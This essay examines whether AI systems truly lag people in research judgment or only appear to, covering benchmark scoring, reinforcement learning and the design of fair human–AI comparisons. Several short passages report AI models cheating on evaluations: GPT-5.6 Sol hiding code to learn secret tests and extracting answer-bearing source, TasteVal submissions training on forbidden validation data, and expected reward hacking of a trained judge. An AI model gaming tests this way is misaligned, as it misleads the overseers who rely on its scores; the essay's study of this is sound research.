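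Length can't be the whole explanation, because models still trail people at rating arguments, which is a short task. Models also did much worse on "messier" (less structured) tasks in the 2025 paper. The version of *TasteVal* with a hidden score comes closest to isolating the effect of checking, since it kept the tasks and the 40-hour limit the same. Hiding the score roughly halved the models' multiplier, but the margin of error was wide and there was no human comparison.

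Everyday work at AI companies is both long and unstructured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examined how much coding agents help the company's own researchers, found that its models did worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the more checkable tasks in METR's original set. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The time horizon is the task length at which agents succeed 50 percent of the time, so a rate of 46 percent suggests a horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

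Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate is about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for work inside Google, according to Faisal's summary. The corresponding figures extrapolated from METR's chart are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam attributes the gap to selection bias in benchmarks, whose makers prefer tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong.

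That bias probably explains some of the difference, but a company's tasks also differ from a benchmark's. Employees leave out information, change their minds, and sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If 15 percent of assigned tasks are impossible for anyone, a system has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. A human expert given the same instructions and no chance to ask questions would have the same trouble, so without a human score the figures don't measure how far AI is behind people.

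OpenAI's results also don't fit a pattern of strong execution and weak judgment. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved checking whether a model's training run was going well, but failed about 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Writing that software is execution, while telling a healthy training run from a failing one takes some interpretation. The coding tasks may, however, have been longer or harder than the checks.

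### Passing the tests is not the same as good code

Automatic tests can overstate how much of an AI's code is ready to use, yet researchers usually take coding scores at face value when they compare them with scores on tests of judgment. In August 2025, METR scored the same code both with automatic tests and with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source software projects, and its code passed the automatic tests about 38 percent of the time. The reviewers found none of it ready to merge into the projects' shared code. Much of it worked but was untidy or lacked proper tests and documentation.

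A METR note from March 2026, listed in its *Progress Report*, found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that pass SWE-Bench's automatic tests. If they rejected the same share of solutions from Claude Mythos Preview, which came out a month later, its 93.9 percent score on SWE-Bench would correspond to about 47 percent acceptable solutions. The true figure may well be higher, since the model is newer. Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so AI's shortfall relative to human programmers is smaller than these figures suggest.

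Models can also get a high score by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts that it was a poor measure of the model's skill.

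These findings support the idea that measurement creates part of the lag. In METR's comparison, changing only how the same code was scored made execution look much worse. Comparing coding scores from automatic tests with expert reviews of research proposals therefore holds execution to a lenient standard and judgment to a strict one. The measured gap would probably shrink if experts reviewed both.

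But the agents did well on what the tests covered and worse on readability and documentation, which the tests left out. We would expect this pattern if developers had trained the agents to pass tests.

### How checking shapes training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it according to how well it does a task. For example, the model might write 16 solutions to a programming task, four of which pass automated tests. Training then makes the choices that led to those four more likely. Developers can repeat this on huge numbers of tasks at little cost.

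Feedback on the choice of a research direction is slow and scarce. If reinforcement learning drives much of AI's progress, AI will improve fastest where results are easy to check. Any real lag in research judgment would then have the same cause as the difficulty of measuring it, which is that the results are hard to check.

The factor 2*q* − 1, by which random errors in an answer key shrink the gap between two judges, also applies to a reward that marks one of two research ideas as better. If the reward is right 65 percent of the time, the signal is 0.3 times as strong as with a perfect reward, and a model needs about 1 ÷ 0.3², or 11, times as many comparisons to learn the same thing. So random errors in the reward slow learning but don't prevent it. Consistent errors do more damage because the model learns them too.

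Epoch AI found some evidence for the training explanation when it examined whether AI progress had sped up. It detected an acceleration in three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and noted that AI companies had targeted these areas and that answers in them are easy to verify. It found no clear acceleration on WeirdML V2, which has models write machine-learning programs without outside tools. A computer scores WeirdML too, but according to Epoch AI, developers had not recently focused reinforcement learning on that kind of setup. This suggests that faster progress depends on developers training for a task, not just on the task being easy to check. The evidence is thin, though, because the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

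### The case for control over exploration

A rival explanation focuses less on the reward than on who makes the choices. People develop taste from late, noisy and incomplete feedback. According to this view, they can do so because they judge half-finished attempts by an internal sense of how well the work is going. Outside feedback only has to correct that sense now and then, so it can be imperfect.

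People make up for a lack of feedback by having control over their work. A student who picks her own question, designs the experiment and sees it fail can trace the failure to her choices. If she only carried out a supervisor's plan, she would learn how to carry out plans rather than how to make them. Language models spend pretraining, the longest part of their training, predicting text that others wrote, and their predictions don't affect what they read next. Later training lets them act, but usually on problems someone else has set.

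Supporters of this view draw an analogy with Richard Held and Alan Hein's experiment on kittens. One kitten walked around a chamber, while another rode in a small carriage and saw the same things. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements by sight. The other failed to stretch out its paws when lowered toward a surface.

Language models can learn some judgment without such control, however. The models that learned to predict citations, journal tiers and expert ratings improved by studying other people's choices, without ever running a project. Defenders of the control view can reasonably answer that these models learned conventional opinion, and that the best taste often means disagreeing with it. But nobody has shown that control would give a model that kind of taste either.

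An experiment like the one with kittens could help decide between the views. Developers would start with two copies of a model. The first would choose research questions and experiments and learn from the outcomes, while the second would study the first's complete records and receive the same rewards. If the first developed much better judgment on new projects, control over the research would matter beyond the reward. If both developed similar judgment, the quality and quantity of feedback would be the more likely bottleneck. In either case, the lag would be real and result from how developers train models.

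### Changing the test or changing the model

A lag could come from a faulty test, a missing skill, or a skill the model has but doesn't use under ordinary instructions. Researchers can look for the source by improving the test or retraining the model, while holding the other fixed.

| Source of the lag | Better test, same model | New training, same test |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Gap shrinks | Score may rise, but only on this kind of test |
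| Missing skill | Gap remains | Gap shrinks, on other tests of the skill too |
| Unused skill | Gap shrinks if the instructions improve | A small amount of training is enough |

A "better test" here means one without shared errors, mismatched baselines or confusing questions. Removing random errors from the answer key would make a gap look larger, as it does in *TASTE*.

Some earlier results fit the first row. When Gong and colleagues asked general models to pick the better of two pitches instead of naming a journal tier, most of the models' deficit disappeared. In *TASTE*, hiding a distracting question seemed to help the leading models, but they remained behind the experts.

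The most detailed evidence for the second column comes from a model trained to rate arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, on expert ratings from LMCA. The model reads a critique and rates it from 0 to 9. It assigns a probability to each digit, and averaging the digits by probability gives a finer rating. Training moved these probabilities toward the expert's rating and penalized near misses less than large errors. The researchers repeated this with five different divisions of the data, each time testing the model on critiques it had not seen.

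The trained model did better than the original in all five, closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of the five divisions, the researchers also trained for longer. The figures below are a weighted measure of how often the model ranks two critiques in the wrong order, so lower is better:

| Training | English critiques | Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
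| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 passes through the data | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longest training run used only 262 critiques. In a separate small comparison, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050, so a few hundred ratings may be enough to bring a small model close to a much larger one at this task.

Since 262 examples are very few for teaching a model to reason about philosophy, the researchers conclude that models have more ability in this area than they normally show. If so, the result belongs in the third row of the table of predictions. Anyone using the model as it is would still face a real lag, but developers could close it with little extra training.

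The model may also have learned to correct for how the critiques were selected, which is less valuable. Most of its gains came from rejecting bad critiques, especially AI-written ones. The untrained model rated 29 percent of the worst AI-written critiques and 10 percent of the worst human-written ones at 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. After training, it rated none of them that high. AI judges had filtered LMCA's AI-written critiques, so the ones that survived tended to be those that AI judges overrate. The researchers call this selection fairly weak, but it would make untrained models look worse than they would on a random set of critiques.

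The improvement persisted when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model had not merely memorized phrases. But it may have learned the preferences of the one expert who rated nearly all of LMCA. Having an unrelated panel rate the same critiques would help settle this. If the model agreed with the panel more than it did before training, it would have learned more than one person's preferences.

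Using such a judge to train other models would be a harder test. A model rewarded whenever the judge approves its arguments might learn to write good arguments, or it might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers expect such exploitation, known as reward hacking, to be a major challenge. Until someone shows that this training improves the arguments, the judge is evidence that AI can learn to imitate expert ratings of arguments, but not that it can learn to write better ones.

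### Progress below the threshold

Even if models really do lag in judgment, they may be catching up without anyone noticing. Researchers often ask only whether a model's idea is good enough to use. If three generations in a row fall short, the models will seem to have made no progress, even though each may have come closer.

One researcher showed this by giving the same task to 12 models from about three years of development, with three attempts each. The task was to reproduce an experiment from a well-known paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two AI debaters argue over which digit appears in an image and take turns revealing single pixels to a judge, who sees only six in all. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met. The number had been rising since GPT-3.5, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly with GPT-5 because almost every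 earlier attempt failed as a whole.

A pass-or-fail verdict hides this kind of progress because a model has to meet every requirement to pass. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently and with the same probability, its chance of meeting all 14 is that probability raised to the 14th power. That chance is 4 percent when the probability per requirement is 80 percent, 23 percent when it is 90, and 87 percent when it is 99. Most of the improvement in the pass rate therefore comes after the model can already meet most of the requirements.

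METR's design task may be a case of this. No design was judged useful, but the more detailed ratings moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. A yes-or-no test would not have shown that change. A better test can fix this kind of measurement problem without any retraining, because testers can go back and score older models on a finer scale.

The comparison with the debate experiment is limited because reproducing a known experiment is mostly execution. The researcher could list the 14 requirements because the correct version already existed. Nobody can write such a list for choosing a research direction, except perhaps years later. Hidden progress is also an easy explanation to abuse, since it is compatible with any flat record. To test it, researchers would have to choose a graded measure in advance and use it to predict when models will first produce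 an evaluation that METR wants to use.

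## What would a fair comparison of research skills require?

To find out how much of the lag comes from the scoring, a fair study would score the same people and AI systems on both execution and judgment, using expert ratings and measured results for each.

### Scoring the same work twice

A study could give each of several hundred small machine-learning problems to an AI system and to a researcher drawn at random from a large group. Both would first write a plan for an experiment, which tests judgment. Both would then write and run the code for a plan that the organizers supply, which tests execution.

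The organizers score all of this work twice. For the rated score, experts read the two plans, or the two programs and write-ups, and say which is better without running anything. For the measured score, the organizers rerun both programs to see which does the job better, and have one standard coding agent carry out both plans to see which leads to the better result. Each of the four scores is the percentage of comparisons the AI system wins, so 50 always means it is level with a typical researcher.

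These invented results, corrected for random errors by the raters, show what different explanations of the lag would predict:

| Explanation | Execution, measured | Execution, rated | Judgment, measured | Judgment, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters undervalue all AI work | 50 | 34 | 50 | 34 |
| Raters undervalue only AI plans | 50 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
| AI judgment really is worse | 50 | 50 | 34 | 34 |
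| Half real, half due to raters | 50 | 42 | 42 | 34 |

The usual comparison, of measured execution with rated judgment, shows a 16-point lag in every row. The score for measured judgment distinguishes the explanations. If it is 50, the lag is an artifact, and if it is 34, the lag is real. If it is below 34, the lag is real and larger than the ratings showed.

If raters picked the better plan 80 percent of the time, a true win rate of 34 percent would appear as about 40 percent without the correction for random errors. To find out how often the raters are right, the organizers can have two researchers work on some of the same problems and compare the ratings of the researchers' plans with the measured results. If the raters judge those pairs accurately but give low ratings to AI plans that later work, they are biased against AI plans.

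Existing studies cover parts of this design. METR scored the same AI-written code with both automatic tests and human reviewers, but covered only execution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on real tasks from its own work. The models may have fallen short because the standard was stricter or because the tasks differed from those in ordinary benchmarks.

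### What the study needs, and the price

The human baseline must be equally strong in both skills, and the simplest way to ensure this is to test the same people on both. Even then, someone with excellent ideas may not have written much code for years, so the organizers should report how the AI system compares with both typical and top researchers on each skill. Ranking the system precisely requires many researchers. Even with 100, chance alone can move its estimated percentile by about 10 points in either direction. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of $9,123 on each human attempt in *TasteVal*. At that rate, 100 attempts at a single task would cost over $900,000.

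People who work without AI are also getting harder to find. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain how this undermined an experiment at METR. The experiment had 57 software developers list their tasks in advance, then randomly assigned which tasks they could use AI on. Many other developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues think this made AI look less useful than it is, presumably because those who gain most from AI were the most likely to decline. They also suspect that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour changed who took part. A human baseline has the same problem if the researchers who still agree to work without AI aren't typical.

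A fair comparison would also give people and models the same time and information, presented in the same format. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues showed the models both proposals side by side, but their main estimate of expert performance simulates a different person scoring each proposal. They also had the models score proposals one at a time, which they describe as a tougher test.

A fair study should report results for humans and AI at equal computing time, to show which chooses experiments better, and at equal cost, to show which a company should hire. Both sides in *TasteVal* had 40 hours of computing time, but one human attempt cost as much as 32 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5, at $282 each.

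A fair comparison should also report a noise ceiling for every score. For measured results, this requires repeating some of the work. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random starting points to see how much chance affects their scores. For ratings, it requires hiring a second panel, which roughly doubles the cost.

Participants must record their choices and predictions, and organizers must fix the scoring rules, before anyone knows the outcomes. The problems must be new, so that no model has read the answers. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of about 30 hours designing and building each task. They keep their tasks secret, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks are fair.

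Somebody also has to try some of the rejected ideas. If reviewers pick 20 ideas out of 100 and teams carry out only those, nobody learns whether the other 80 were worse. The organizers could save money by running 36 projects instead of 100: the 20 picks and a random 16 of the rest, counting each of those 16 as five rejected ideas. If two of the 16 succeed, the best estimate is that 10 of the 80 would have, but the true number could be anywhere from 2 to about 30.

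The organizers should assign these ideas to teams at random, as Si and colleagues did, and hide the ideas' sources and ratings. Otherwise the strongest teams may take the most admired ideas and make the reviewers look like better judges than they are. But with random assignment, skilled people spend months on projects they would not have chosen, and they may not try as hard.

### How many comparisons are enough

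Suppose a future model scores 72 percent on a test like *TASTE*, where experts score 77. The number of pairs each side must judge to establish that difference is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 percent. With scores of 0.72 and 0.77, *n* is about 1,190 pairs for the model and the same number for the experts.

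*TASTE* has 92 pairs, so researchers would detect a five-point difference only about 12 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, they would need it to be about 19 points.

The comparison needs fewer pairs if the model and the experts judge the same ones, because only pairs that exactly one of them gets right help to separate them. If that happens on 20 percent of pairs, about 630 pairs are enough. Errors in the answer key increase the number needed. If the true accuracies are 72 and 77 percent and the key is right 80 percent of the time, the measured scores will be about 63 and 66 percent. Detecting that three-point difference takes about 4,000 pairs per group.

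These figures assume independent pairs, but many pairs in *TASTE* share a proposal. A test with 1,200 independent pairs needs 2,400 proposals. If four experts each spend ten minutes on a proposal, rating all of them takes 1,600 hours of expert time. At $119 an hour, the rate at which Jaffe and Sherburn valued their experts' time, the ratings would cost about $190,000.

Carrying out the 2,400 projects to see how they turn out would take people more than 120 years of full-time work and cost about $29 million, assuming the 103 hours per project that researchers averaged in the study by Si and colleagues. AI agents could do it for less than $700,000, at $282 per project. But an agent may be better at carrying out ideas that resemble its own, so people should also carry out a random sample to check whether the same ideas do better.

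The study with four scores needs fewer comparisons if the lag is large. Distinguishing a 50% win rate from a 34% one takes about 150 comparisons for each score, while distinguishing 50% from 42% takes about 600. If each comparison needed its own expert attempt at the *TasteVal* price, measuring judgment alone would cost about $1.4 million for 150 comparisons or $5.5 million for 600. The study would also need different tasks, because results vary so much between tasks that 150 attempts at the same eight would not be enough. Designing 150 tasks at 30 hours each would take another 4,500 hours.

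### Choosing a yardstick

The rated scores could come from citations or acceptance decisions instead of expert ratings, and each choice involves a different compromise:

| Yardstick | Reliability | Delay | Cost | Covers problem choice? | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | Near chance for first impressions, much higher after discussion and filtering | Hours | About $20 per rating | Yes, as experts see it | Write persuasively |
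| Citations | Exact counts, but a weak to moderate link to quality | Months to years | Almost nothing | Partly, though popular topics have an advantage | Pick fashionable topics |
| Acceptance | Two committees disagree on about a quarter of papers | Months | Little for past decisions, a finished paper for new ones | Partly, mixed with execution and writing | Submit many papers or misreport results |
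| Measured result | High if others can rerun the work | Days to months | $282 (AI) to $9,123 (expert) per *TasteVal* attempt | Hardly, since someone else usually sets the problem | Break the rules of the task |

Measured results and expert ratings are most useful together because they make up for each other's weaknesses. If a panel's ratings predict measured results on problems that have both, its ratings deserve more trust on problems where nothing can be measured. Even then, a panel that is good at spotting experiments that work might not recognize which questions matter.

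Measured results also need to be checked for cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for cheating in every *TasteVal* submission, then confirmed the flagged cases by hand and threw them out. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on the validation data, which every task forbids. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four of the newest models, including Opus 5.5. Auditors can compare a submission's code with written rules, which makes cheating easier to check for here than with ratings or citations, where no rule forbids choosing a fashionable topic.

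### Proposals already made

Three recent proposals would each supply part of such a study. Epoch AI's task inventory is modeled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET's descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, it lists analyzing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software as one task of a computer scientist. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and it divided work more finely where taste is needed, such as in deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe.

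The inventory would be most useful for choosing what to test. If the organizers drew tasks from it at random, they could not fill the execution half with short, checkable jobs. Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might do research in ways that don't resemble today's human work, in which case a list based on that work would miss what matters.

Epoch AI also rates how far AI automates each task, from 0 (not used) to 5 (fully autonomous), and calls these ratings quite subjective. The ratings are weak evidence about judgment, as are other measures of what people delegate. At level 3, for example, AI does large parts of a task but a "human still makes calls," even though the AI's judgment might be good.

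Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, several of which concern how much companies use AI. One of these is a survey about major decisions, such as which research to prioritize and when to launch a large training run. It would ask, for instance, whether AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendations largely unchanged. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey would not capture whether the decisions were good, and that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A company could learn more by recording the AI's recommendation before each decision and checking the results later. When the AI and the staff disagreed on a low-stakes decision, the company could even choose at random whose advice to follow.

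Another metric would use software to track how researchers divide their time between activities such as debugging code and designing experiments. If AI took over execution first, the share of time spent on design should rise. But it would also rise if researchers kept design for themselves because they enjoy it, and the software would miss any thinking they do away from the screen.

The most informative test of judgment is an experiment that compares people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same tasks. Chan and colleagues point out that how to interpret a mixed team's result depends on how its members work together. To isolate problem choice, the organizers could have a person choose the problem for half of the teams and a model choose it for the other half, with the same AI doing everything else. If the teams with human choosers got better results, people would still be contributing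 something by choosing the problem. People vary and are hard to retest, so comparing results from different years would be difficult.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of finding people who will work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

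Random assignment makes it unlikely that the Fable 5 group did better because it had stronger participants. But the speedup could have come from faster coding, better ideas about what to try, or less need for supervision. A second random assignment could separate these explanations by having the person decide what to try next in half of the sessions and the model decide in the other half. If Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.6 were larger when the model decided, that would be evidence that Fable 5 has better experimental taste.

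A fixed task can't test problem choice. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes how much AI helps with the tasks people did before, how much it helps with the tasks they do now, and how much it increases the value of their work. These can differ widely because people take on different work once AI makes some tasks easier. The pilot measured help with a set task, but good problem choice would mainly increase the value of the work.

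The best records of real problem choices are probably inside AI companies, which have reasons to keep them secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. Access would therefore not settle the order of skills without records designed to compare choices with outcomes.

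### Is there a fact about which question is better?

All of this assumes that some research questions are better than others, which Hall and Myers thought might not be true in political science. If it isn't true in general, no measure of problem choice can be objective, and even perfect agreement between experts would show only what they prefer.

But this objection counts equally against the claim that AI lags. If no question is better than any other, AI can't be worse than people at choosing them, and its choices can only differ from theirs. That difference may matter to whoever pays for the research, but it would reflect different preferences rather than less skill.

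Much of choosing a research problem also concerns ordinary facts, such as whether a project will finish on time, give a clear answer, and change anyone's plans. People and models can forecast these things, and the organizers can score the forecasts later.

Once someone has set a goal, which problems serve it best is also a factual question. Suppose the goal is to train a certain model more cheaply, and there are 12 problems whose solution might help, from filtering the data to using memory more efficiently. Each participant picks three. Teams then spend the same amount of time on each of the 12, and the organizers measure how much each solution saves. If the best three together save 30 percent and a participant's three save 24, the participant captured four-fifths of the possible savings. Twelve projects are a lot of work, but the organizers can use the same results to score any number of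 participants, provided they all chose before the results came out. Two teams should work on each problem, since one might fail through bad luck.

Where no such goal exists, organizers can still avoid some disputes about values. Raters in *TASTE* sometimes disagreed only about how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty. Organizers could have experts score proposals on each criterion separately, then test participants only on pairs in which one proposal is clearly better on one criterion and at least as good on the other two. That proposal would be the better choice however someone weighted the criteria. Such pairs are easier than most real choices, so a model could do well on them and still choose badly when the more important proposal is less tractable.

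Neither test covers setting the goal, which some researchers will say is the most important part of taste. To include it, the organizers would have to define in advance what counts as a bad choice of goal, and people with different values may not accept their definition.
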